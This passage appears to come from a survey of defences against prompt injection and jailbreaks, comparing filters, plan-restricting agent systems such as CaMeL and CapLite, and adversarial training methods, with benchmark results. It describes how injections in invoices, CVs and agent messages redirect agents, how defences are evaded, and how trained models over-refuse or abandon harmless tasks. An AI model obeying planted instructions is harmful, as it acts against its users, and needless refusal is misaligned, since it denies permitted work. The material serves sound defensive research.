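| Back-translation | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | 37.9% → 10.3% | −58.7 | 15.1 |
| Input word filter | 26.6% → 9.9% | −69.0 | 37.9% → 7.4% | −55.2 | 5.6 |
| JailGuard | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 | 37.9% → 17.5% | −11.0 | 79.9 |
| SmoothLLM | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | 37.9% → 30.5% | +1.4 | 104.4 |
| PrimeGuard | not tested | not tested | 37.9% → 6.9% | −4.0 | 23.7 |
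| Perplexity filter | not tested | not tested | 37.7% → 34.9% | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| GradSafe | not tested | not tested | 38.3% → 36.8% | −3.0 | 12.1 |
| RPO | not tested | not tested | 37.9% → 41.2% | −1.8 | 12.8 |

Back-translation uses a helper model to reconstruct the request from the response. JailGuard compares the responses to eight altered copies of a prompt. Three other methods in the table are not simple text rules. PrimeGuard assesses a request's risk and routes it accordingly, GradSafe analyses the model's gradients, and RPO adds an optimised safety text to the prompt.

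The output word filter has the lowest attack success rate on both groups of models because it blocks nearly everything, so the result is weak evidence about word lists. Both word filters are deliberately simple baselines, and by default they block any text that lacks a phrase typical of a refusal, such as "I cannot". The output filter also blocks text that contains any of ten words, including "illegal", "crack" and "virus". A correct answer to a multiple-choice question rarely includes a refusal phrase, so the filter replaces it with a refusal. A list of ten words alone would presumably have reduced accuracy much less and stopped far fewer attacks.

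Back-translation reduced accuracy even more on the hosted models, but refusals on those models rose by only 5.3 points. Most of the loss therefore came from wrong or unusable answers, which a user may find harder to notice than a refusal.

The perplexity filter in the table appears harmless and nearly useless. It generates five candidate responses, scores them with the protected model, and returns the one with the lowest perplexity if it falls below a threshold. The method Alon and Kamfonas proposed instead scores the incoming prompt with a separate model. Scoring responses could catch a garbled one, but fluent instructions for something harmful have low perplexity under the model that has just generated them. The original method might not have helped much here either, since the GCG suffix attack succeeded only 8.2% of the time against the local models without any defence.

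SmoothLLM did very well in the earlier work against GCG, the attack it was designed for, but made only modest gains in this comparison, where most of the attacks probably do not depend on exact characters. This is another reason not to judge a defence by the attack it was designed for. SmoothLLM was also the slowest of the nine defences.

### Familiar and unfamiliar injections

*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested eight defences against injections at three levels of difficulty. The easy level used established attack techniques on prompts with a single task. The medium level added newer techniques, such as emotional pressure, and the hard level mixed injected instructions with legitimate tasks in the same prompt. Four of the defences were templates: a warning, a repeated task, delimiters and a random sequence of characters.

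The templates did well on the easy level, with a false-positive rate of zero. On the medium level, their published false-positive rate was 100% and their false-negative rate, the share of attacks missed, was 88–99%. On the hard level, the false-positive rate was 83–90% and the false-negative rate was 31–38%.

These numbers are hard to believe as they stand. Under the paper's definitions of both rates, which are the usual ones, the templates on the medium level flagged every harmless prompt and almost no attacks, so reversing every verdict would have produced an excellent detector. However, a template only changes the prompt before the model answers, and the definitions do not specify how an answer is counted as a flag. The paper's own discussion says that attack success rate and utility under attack suit preventive defences better.

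The figures have a second problem. DataSentinel, a trained detector, missed 0%, 55% and 28% of attacks on the benchmark's three levels but 67% overall. The overall rate cannot exceed 55% if it is an average of the three. The exact rates therefore deserve little weight.

The general pattern is more believable because it also appears with PromptArmor, a defence that uses an LLM to look for injections and has consistent figures. PromptArmor missed 4% of attacks at the easy level, 12% at medium and 35% at hard. A template that passes a test made of familiar attacks may likewise offer little protection against new ones.

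Wang, Zhang and Gu's own defence compares tasks and ignores wording as far as possible. An LLM summarises the tasks in the system prompt and in the user's prompt, and flags the input if any of the user's tasks is unrelated to the system's. This avoids an endless list of phrases, but the defence then depends on how accurately the LLM compares the tasks. With GPT-5 mini, it wrongly flagged under 0.1% of harmless inputs and missed under 0.1% of attacks on their benchmark; on AgentDojo, the rates were 2.4% and 3.4%. With the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, it wrongly flagged 14.5% of harmless inputs on their benchmark. The defence also has trouble when the attacker's task resembles the user's, as when the user wants the cheapest hotel and the injection asks for the most expensive.

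### Broader rules and useful cheap ones

A text rule matches the form of an attack, so an attacker can evade it by changing the form while keeping the aim. A rule that blocks an English phrase misses its French translation, and a rule for the French misses the same sentence in base64. The developer can add a rule for each case, usually after somebody has found the gap, or write a broader rule, such as blocking all encoded text. The broader rule would stop some new attacks, but it would also block a programmer who wants help with an encoded file.

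False flags add up even when each rule is narrow. If each of ten rules wrongly flags a different 0.1% of harmless prompts, together they flag 1%. In the earlier example of a service with a million prompts a day, that rate was enough to make most flags wrong.

Fixed rules are still useful when a mistake does little harm. Jain and colleagues suggest sending high-perplexity prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them. If a service paraphrased only the 8.9% of ordinary prompts that the windowed filter flagged, and each lost 10% in quality, the average loss across all ordinary prompts would be about 0.9%. Checking the input first also saves computing, since an output filter can act only after the model has generated the output, as *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) points out. A list of exact strings remains a good way to block published attacks that are reused unchanged, and it causes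 very few false alarms if the strings are long.

Fixed rules work best when they look for something with a fixed form. A company knows its own secret keys, so ordinary code can search every response for them, though it may miss a key the model has spelled out or encoded. Rules on an agent's actions have a similar advantage, because a developer can list every tool the agent may use but not every sentence that might cause it to use one.

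## Restricting what an agent may do

An injected request to send money can be worded in any way, but an agent can carry it out only by calling a payment tool. Code between the model and its tools can therefore ignore the wording and check which tool the agent is calling, with which arguments, and where those arguments came from. Most systems of this kind also fix the plan before the agent reads any outside material, so that the material cannot add steps.

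### Paying an invoice with CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, divides an agent into two language models and an ordinary software interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work together. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads outside material and returns values, such as a name or a date, but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a short function someone has written for that tool) checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

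Suppose a user asks the agent to read Acme's invoice, pay £200 to account 1234 with the invoice number as the reference, and say what the invoice was for. The planning model writes a program that reads the file, gets the invoice number and description from the quarantined model, makes one payment and reports the description. The payment policy, an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, does not allow the recipient or the amount to come from an untrusted source.

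| Change planted in the invoice | Result |
|---|---|
| An order to make a second payment | Blocked, because the program contains only one payment |
| A different account or amount | No effect, because the program takes both from the request |
| A false invoice number | Reaches the payment, because the policy does not cover the reference |
| A false description of the goods | Reaches the user in the answer |

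If the user had written only "pay Acme's invoice", the account and amount would have had to come from the file. The policy would then block the genuine payment as well as a payment to an attacker's account, because a tag records only where a number came from and can't show whether it is correct.

In practice, restricted agents often fail to complete harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL and an extension of their own on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. Both systems blocked 17 tasks for breaking a policy, including six of the 16 banking tasks. Another 22 failed under both because the plan did not do what the user wanted.

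A plan can also contain a choice that depends on untrusted data. If the user says to pay an invoice only if it is overdue, a false date in the file can trigger or prevent the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design to agents that operate a screen, calls this branch steering. On a screen, an attacker might use a fake button to make the agent take a harmful branch already in the plan. A defence in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) asks the user for clarification before finalising the plan if only an untrusted observation could show whether the condition is met.

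### Letting a model write the restrictions

CaMeL's policies take work to write. In three other systems, a language model writes restrictions for each request, and ordinary code or another model enforces them.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model list the tools and arguments an agent may use. If a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, the initial policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent has read the list, the model may propose permission to read other mail and post to Slack. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the proposed policy with the current one. A narrower policy takes effect automatically, while one that permits anything new needs approval. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. But the researchers approved every expansion automatically in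 that test, to imitate a careless user, so the approval requirement contributed nothing to the result. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fixes a graph of tool calls in advance. The agent can fill in missing arguments as it works, but it can add only calls that read information. The average success rate of four types of attack on GPT-4o-mini fell from 13.2% to 0.7%, while token use more than doubled. The graph alone does not protect a tool that the plan already uses. If a user is paying a bill, for example, an attacker can redirect the money by changing the account number. *IPIGuard* therefore adds a prompt-based technique to keep planted values out of the real call.

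DRIFT, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), plans a sequence of tool calls with a checklist of arguments for each. If the agent makes a call that departs from this plan and changes something, a model judges whether the call fits the user's intent. Another component removes conflicting instructions from tool results. DRIFT reduced the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to 1.4%.

*APEX* (2026) observes that a system that fixes the plan for a task in advance must either refuse legitimate departures from that plan or judge them in a context the attacker has influenced. A model used to judge them can make the same mistakes as the model it protects.

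### CapLite and 15 smaller models

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested in *CapLite* whether smaller models can write their own restrictions. They ran each defence on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and used the same model for every role within a defence. They tested each model on 929 attacked AgentDojo tasks, or 13,935 in total.

| Defence | Models with a successful attack | Successful attacks | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Tokens per task |
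|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 14 | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 13 | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 11 | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 3 | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Even DRIFT's four clean results mean little, because the agent completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks on those models. Larger models did not write safer policies either. Within the Qwen3 family, attacks succeeded against Progent 3.0% of the time on the smallest model and 14.2% on the largest. The larger models were also easier to inject without a defence, and the policies they wrote did not offset that vulnerability.

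When CaMeL failed, it usually did nothing. Its policies do not depend on the agent's model, so a badly written program tends to crash instead of letting an attack through. With Granite-4.2-8B, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68% of cases.

CapLite, the researchers' own defence, uses fixed rules to derive its policy from the tools' documentation. Code uses verbs such as "get" and "send" to distinguish read tools from write tools, which change something. It also marks the arguments that determine whom or what a call affects, such as recipients, amounts and web addresses. The model commits to a list of write calls based only on the user's request. It can look up missing values later, but before each write, code checks that every marked argument exactly matches a value in the request, so a request that mentions £100 does not authorise a payment of £1.

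With this defence, the agent could pay the £200 to account 1234. If the account number appeared only in the invoice, CapLite would ask the user to confirm it. Nobody answered these questions in the experiment, so those tasks counted as failures. They made up 8–12% of CapLite's failures on harmless tasks. In 43% of failures, the small model had planned the wrong write calls or left some out.

Without CapLite's final check on arguments, 106 of 7,432 attacks on eight of the models succeeded, and benign utility rose by 5.6 points. When the check was kept but the model could add write calls after reading outside text, 53 attacks succeeded. An attacker can do harm with values the user has already mentioned, for example by having the agent delete a file it was only supposed to summarise.

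Xu and colleagues also attacked the design directly by planting a record with the same description as the one the user had asked for. The attack failed in all 104 attempts, but it succeeded in 23 of 103 against a variant that accepted any record whose description matched the request.

None of the 13,935 attack attempts succeeded, which is a useful check that the code works, though all of them used one benchmark. A stronger reason to expect the result to hold for new wordings is that no text in a tool result can alter the committed list. But utility under attack was 21 points lower than with no defence. The average lead over CaMeL was small, and results differed widely between models. CaMeL was more than 12 points ahead on two Gemma models that could write its programs reliably.

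### Agents that instruct other agents

A team of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes such a team being asked to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent queried the database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. An instruction planted in the database could not change the coordinator's plan, but the coordinator pasted the summary, with the instruction in it, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user and planned an extra email sending the applicants' details to an outside address.

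The researchers' remedy, Multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model has no access to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a version of AgentDojo that splits the tools among several agents. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. They set no tool policies, so these results show only the effect of protecting the plans.

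The table gives the attack success rate without CaMeL and the share of harmless tasks completed under each arrangement.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
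| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the extra loss from Multi-CaMeL, compared with ordinary CaMeL, as modest. That fits their other benchmark, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where the extra loss averaged 3.2 points. On this benchmark it averages 8.7 points, and the total loss compared with no CaMeL is about 32 points. GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 points with no measured gain in security, although stronger attacks might have revealed one. GPT-4.1 gained the most protection but completed fewer than a third as many tasks.

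Most of the failures occurred because the agents committed to a plan before seeing the data. In several of the maintenance tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested dates or machine and returned similar data instead. The calling program could no longer be changed, so it continued with the wrong data.

### What the guarantee covers

CapLite's guarantee, which Xu and colleagues call write integrity, has two parts:

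- The write calls that the agent executes come from the list it committed to before reading any tool result, in the same order. The agent may stop early but cannot add a call.
- Every argument that determines whom or what a write affects is a value from the user's request or one the user has confirmed.

This guarantee assumes that the user, the tools and the tools' documentation are trustworthy, and that the attacker controls only text in the data that tools return. It also depends on the code classifying tools and arguments correctly. It does not cover dates, message bodies or the final answer, so a planted line could change when the agent pays Acme. It also does not ensure that the agent uses each value for the right purpose. If the request mentions two accounts, a payment to the wrong one could still pass the check.

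CaMeL guarantees that the agent follows a plan based only on trusted information. Outside text can select a branch of that plan but cannot add one. Protection for tool-call arguments depends on the policies and on accurate tags. Peters-Gill and colleagues note a known gap in the current interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a stricter rule. Once the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof shows that an injection then cannot leak anything that the task itself would not have disclosed. The main theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that the model's decision to obey does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content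 and order of messages but not their timing. It covers only leaks, not harmful actions that reveal nothing.

Dongol also shows that approving the exact message protects against an attack that approving the use of the email tool does not. If the user approves only the tool, an injected call can use up that approval to send private data before the agent sends the genuine reply. A monitor that denies every call would satisfy Dongol's definition of security, so a proof of this kind needs to be paired with a measurement of utility.

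### Where action rules do not help

The recruiter's assistant from earlier sections may need only a tool that opens CVs. It produces a score, and a hidden line in a CV can raise that score without changing any tool call. An and colleagues argue that manipulated text poses limited practical risk because it triggers no action, but here a person acts on the text. Xu and colleagues excluded the one AgentDojo attack that tries only to place a sentence in the agent's answer, so the 13,935 attempts do not include it. In the example they show, the agent repeated the planted sentence under CapLite, Progent and IPIGuard.

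Jailbreaks of a chatbot, such as the request for a cruel poem, are out of reach too, since they need no tool call.

Other tasks need a tool, but the user does not specify exactly how to use it. *ROPE* (2026) sorts 57 AgentDojo tasks by how much the user has specified. In 25 the request specifies everything, in 26 it leaves some argument open, and in six it leaves the action itself open. More than half of the tasks therefore depend on information the agent has not yet read. For the most open kind, such as paying whatever bills appear on a to-do list, An and colleagues advise users not to give the instruction. This is sound security advice, but it rules out some of the chores people want an agent to do.

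Someone also has to write the rules. CaMeL's setup for AgentDojo includes 28 policies for tools that change something, and the outputs of 46 other functions need tags. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a conventional program has a developer who can set its permissions, while an agent may have only a user with no security expertise. CapLite avoids most of this work, and its automatic classification of all 74 AgentDojo tools matched an independent set of labels. It was less accurate on arguments, treating 17 of 79 as dates or settings when they were labelled as needing protection.

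Rules are hardest to write for very general tools. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adaptations of CaMeL and Progent that controlled shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Neither measurably improved security, and Progent reduced utility by 64–75% on three of the four models with utility results. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptations. Still, a rule that lets an agent email only Alice is much easier to get right than a rule about which shell commands a programming task might need.

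### More wordings and more tasks

If an agent's plan contains one payment, a demand for a second fails however it is worded, because the plan doesn't include it. Nobody has to collect examples of different wordings, as they would for a text filter, and checking the millionth takes no more work than checking the first.

New tasks take more work. A company that gives its agent a calendar has to decide which arguments of each calendar tool need protection, and one that adds a second agent has to carry the tags across to it. If a task depends on what the agent reads, the company has to either grant a wider permission, which an attacker may exploit, or have the system ask the user. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval on AgentDojo, but the number of questions grows with the number of tasks. If a company's agents ran 10,000 tasks a day and one in 20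 needed confirmation, its staff would have to make 500 decisions a day, even if nobody attacked.

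## Training a model on attacks

Rules on tool calls do not help against some attacks, such as the hidden line that raises a candidate's score. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on many attacks to teach it to ignore such lines, and hopes that it will also resist attacks it has never seen.

### The objective and the loop

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, start from an objective that researchers developed for image classifiers:

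min over *θ* of E[ max over *x* in *C*(*x̂*) of *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) ].

Here *x̂* is an ordinary input, such as a CV with instructions for scoring it, *y* is the right response and *θ* is the model's weights. *C*(*x̂*) contains every version of the input that an attacker could produce. The loss *L* is high when the model responds badly. The inner part finds the planted text that makes the model do worst. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average (E) of that worst loss over the training inputs.

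Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, since *C* includes every text that would fit in a CV. In practice, developers approximate it with a loop:

1. Collect ordinary tasks, including some with outside material.
2. Generate attacks and plant them in that material.
3. Pair each attacked task with the response the model should give.
4. Mix in tasks without attacks, so that the model stays useful.
5. Train the model.
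6. Attack the new version and return to step 2.

The second step can be very slow. GCG, the suffix attack, took more than 30 minutes per example in 2024. At that speed, one machine would need over a year to attack the about 19,000 examples in a typical training set for this purpose. SecAlign therefore uses simple attacks written in advance and stops after step 5.

### One example through two recipes

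In a training example from the SecAlign paper, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data specifies that the function should determine whether a number is prime. The researchers add an unrelated question from elsewhere in the dataset about whether dinosaurs exist. The desired response is the function, and the undesired response is that dinosaurs are extinct. The dataset already contains both answers, so nobody has to write or label anything.

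Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given response. If *x* is the attacked input and *y*⁺ the desired response, the loss is −log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*). The undesired response, *y*⁻, plays no part. SecAlign uses both responses in a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its loss is

−log σ( *β*[log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − *β*[log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*) − log *p*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ),

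where *p*₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and *β* is 0.1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the function over the dinosaur answer more strongly than the starting model did. The table shows the difference between the two recipes with invented log-probabilities.

| Stage | Function | Dinosaur answer | StruQ loss | SecAlign loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
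| Before training | −60 | −20 | 60 | 0.69 |
| Function more likely | −50 | −20 | 50 | 0.31 |
| Dinosaur answer also less likely | −50 | −60 | 50 | 0.007 |

StruQ's loss is the same in the last two rows, so it does not directly penalize answering the planted question. In an experiment with Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the undesired response fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign.

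The two recipes also differ in how they keep the model useful. StruQ leaves half of its training examples free of attacks. SecAlign trains only on attacked examples, but discourages large changes to the model by comparing it with the starting model.

Both sets of original results are now dated and come from small models. StruQ's tests used Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on 208 tasks. No hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. The success rate of TAP, an automated search that produces readable attacks, fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral, but GCG still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. With the defence, a judge model preferred Llama's answers to a reference model's 67.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% without it. For Mistral, the figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

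The SecAlign paper tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct on the same kind of task. The strongest automated attack succeeded 89% and 97% of the time, respectively, without a defence, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. The paper measured no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. However, it counted an attack as successful only if the response began with a particular word, so a model that wrote the function and then obeyed the planted instruction would have passed.

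### An agent that stopped answering

SecAlign's utility test consisted of single questions and answers. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and tested the resulting model on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP (a set of web-browsing tasks).

| Training | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: benign utility | WASP: benign utility |
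|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.0% | 6.2% | 45.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.9% | 84.5% | 59.5% |

SecAlign stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent could hardly do anything. In the training examples, the attack always came at the end of the data, and the model had apparently learned to ignore the last instruction in the last message. An agent's system prompt often contains instructions too, which leaves the user's genuine request last. A model trained this way returned an empty response when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

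Meta-SecAlign plants about half of the attacks at the beginning of the data instead. With every other setting unchanged, this raised benign utility on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%. It also takes both training responses from the model itself, before any defensive training. The desired response answers the task without the attack, and the undesired one answers only the planted instruction. With responses from an old OpenAI model, benign utility was again 15.5%. Responses from GPT-5 gave 57.7% and a higher attack success rate. The researchers attribute these worse results to the model learning to copy another model's style.

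The defended model's lead of almost 25 points over the undefended one should not be credited to security training in general. In the logs, the defended model produced valid tool calls more often and got stuck in loops less often, but the researchers could not say why. On three other models, benign utility on AgentDojo fell by one or two points. On one of these, Qwen3.6-27B, attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

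These are results for fixed attacks. GCG still succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70B model, and later adaptive attacks did much better.

### Fixed attacks and regenerated ones

A fixed attack set takes little compute and is easy to share, but once the model resists the attacks in it, further training on them helps little. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) generates new attacks against the current model throughout training. For each example, a helper model proposes eight versions, the current model responds to each, and a judge scores the responses. This repeats for 30 rounds, and training uses the best of the 240 attempts. The 19,157 examples require about 4.6 million attempts in total. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 288 processor-hours.

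The researchers reused these attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large. The training took only 56 processor-hours because it required no new attacks.

SecPO also changes the loss. SecAlign compares the model with its starting version on the attacked input, where the starting version often obeys the attack. SecPO compares the model's behaviour on the attacked input with the starting version's behaviour on the clean input. Suppose that, with the dinosaur question removed, the starting model gives the function a log-probability of −45 and the dinosaur answer −150. In the last row of the earlier table, SecAlign's loss was 0.007, so training had almost stopped. SecPO's loss would be about 9.5, because the dinosaur answer's log-probability of −60 is still far above −150.

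The next table gives the share of 1,024 test cases in which an automated search succeeded within 800 attempts. The training attacks came from a different search method.

| Training attacks and loss | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks regenerated | Qwen3.6-27B, attacks reused |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed attacks, DPO loss | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Optimised attacks, DPO loss | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Optimised attacks, SecPO loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

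Training on optimised attacks helped both models, but the new loss helped Qwen more than the attacks did. The table does not show how much better regenerated attacks are than reused ones, because the researchers did not train the same model both ways. A small developer could reasonably start with the saved set of attacks.

The training did not noticeably reduce the usefulness of either model. Qwen's benign utility on AgentDojo was 89.7% before training and 90.7% after. The adaptive attack succeeded in 8.8% of AgentDojo cases (seven of 80), compared with 81.3% without a defence. The training examples contained no agent tasks, so what the model learned must carry over to them.

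The StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO papers share a first author, Sizhe Chen, and a source of training examples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than matching results from four independent groups would be.

### Rewarding the model's own attempts

StruQ and SecAlign train on responses written in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the better attempts more likely. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe a simple reward for agents:

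*r* = *u*(1 − *a*),

where *u* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if not, and *a* is 1 if it completes the attacker's. An agent that gives up gets the same reward as one that obeys the attacker, namely zero. The agent must find out by trial and error which part of a long attempt was at fault.

A response can also be partly right. The model might write the prime-number function correctly and then add a sentence about dinosaurs. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, therefore score each token separately. The model responds to the attacked input, and a frozen copy of the starting model reads the same response as if it were an answer to the clean input. The score for token *z* is

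log *p*₀(*z* | clean input) − log *p*(*z* | attacked input),

with both probabilities also depending on the tokens already written. If both models give a token in the function a probability of 0.9, its score is zero. If the first dinosaur token has a probability of 0.5 given the attacked input but 0.0001 given the clean one, its score is about −8.5. Training then discourages the second sentence without discouraging the function.

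On Qwen3.6-27B, Peng and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that gives each whole response one reward. The reward came from a judge model that checked whether the response followed the injection. The adaptive attack in the table comes from an attacker model trained separately against each version.

| Training | AgentDojo: fixed attacks | AgentDojo: benign utility | Text tasks: adaptive attack | Average of seven utility tests |
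|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 92.8% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5.5% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| GRPO | 0.7% | 82.5% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 4.7% | 90.7% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

GRPO has the best result in the first column, but it lowered benign utility by about ten points on the same benchmark. SecOPD's result against the adaptive attack is impressive but applies only to that attack. In the SecPO paper's later tests, a different search succeeded against SecOPD 86.7% of the time.

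SecOPD also teaches the model to reason as if the injection were not there. Peng and colleagues point out that this could make attacks harder to detect for a detector that looks for signs of them in the model's reasoning.

### Changing internal representations

Two methods from 2024 act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a word. Researchers developed both mainly to defend against jailbreaks.

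Circuit breakers target harmful output, whatever prompt led to it. The developer collects harmful and ordinary text, then compares the activations each text produces in the model being trained with those it produces in the original model. On harmful text, training makes the two sets of activations less similar until they point in unrelated directions. On ordinary text, it keeps them close. A model that starts to write something harmful should then produce nonsense or stop.

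This method suits the chatbot asked for a cruel poem better than the recruiter's assistant, which still has to score the CV. The output the attacker wants from the assistant, such as a high score, is also not harmful in itself. Training against jailbreaks may also make a model worse at handling harmless prompts, and He et al. cite the original circuit-breaker paper among their evidence for this.

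Latent adversarial training keeps the min–max objective but moves the attack inside the model:

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *h* + *δ*, *y*) ].

The training program searches for the small change *δ* to the activations that does the most damage, rather than searching for words, and *ε* limits the size of that change. Activations vary continuously, so the program can calculate which way to push them, which is much faster than trying out words. The drawback is that there may be no real text that produces this change, in which case the model learns to resist attacks that nobody could make. SecPO tried a related shortcut, attacking the numbers that represent the input words. This was faster than searching for text, but SecPO did not find it effective against injections.

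### Hardening Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google used adversarial training on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5. The researchers first generated varied conversations in which an agent uses tools and has access to private information. Their automated red-teaming system then produced thousands of successful attacks. To get responses to train on, they added a warning to the prompt, kept the responses in which the attack failed, and used another model to check that each one still followed the user's request. They trained Gemini on these examples with supervised fine-tuning and also used reinforcement learning.

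The table compares attack success rates on Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 for attacks that try to make the agent send out a passport number. All the attacks adapted to the model under test. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

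The average of the six attack success rates fell from 89% to 42%. Most of the protection was against Beam Search, which produces strings of odd tokens. TAP, which produces ordinary prose, remained almost as successful as before with the unfamiliar calendar tool. On a reused set of 1,799 attacked prompts, with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, which makes the protection look much stronger.

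It is hard to say how much of the change came from adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in many other ways. The researchers suspect that its greater ability made it more vulnerable to attacks written in ordinary prose, so the training may have helped more than the table suggests. The report gives little evidence on whether the training made the model less useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard, but it was not compared with the same model without adversarial training.

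Other developers have since described similar loops. He et al. list OpenAI's 2025 report on hardening its Atlas browser and a 2026 Microsoft report on MAI-Thinking-1 among examples of automated red-teaming used for training. Chen et al. note in the SecPO paper that production-scale recipes remain proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat this work.

### Needless refusals and abandoned tasks

A model learns whatever distinguishes the rewarded responses from the others, which may not be what the developer intended. Position was a reliable clue in SecAlign's training, so the model learned to use it. Similarly, if most training examples with commands in a document are attacks, a model may learn to stop whenever it sees a command, even in harmless instructions such as a recipe.

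When He et al. trained Llama-3.1-8B on attacks from two automated red-teaming methods, its benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 40.2% to about 16% with supervised fine-tuning and to 26–30% with a single reward. They suggest that fine-tuning on recorded actions gives an agent no guidance once it departs from the recording, and that a single reward does not show where an attempt went wrong. Their own system, which adds a score for each token, avoided the loss.

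Commercial models may have the same problem. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent often has to change its plan after reading outside data, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the 60 harmless tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. SecPO reports that, on inspection of the results, excessive refusals explained much of Opus's lower score. The study had no version of Opus without security training for comparison, so it could not show that the training caused the refusals.

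A builder can look for this damage by running the same harmless tasks before and after training and comparing the results task by task, since an average score can hide it. SecOPD raised Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems from 92.7% to 94.3%, but Peng and colleagues still found 46 problems that the original model had solved and the trained one was marked as failing. Only four involved faulty mathematics. In 20, the trained model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled the final answer, and in ten it stopped before finishing. In the other 12, it gave a correct answer that the scoring program failed to recognise.

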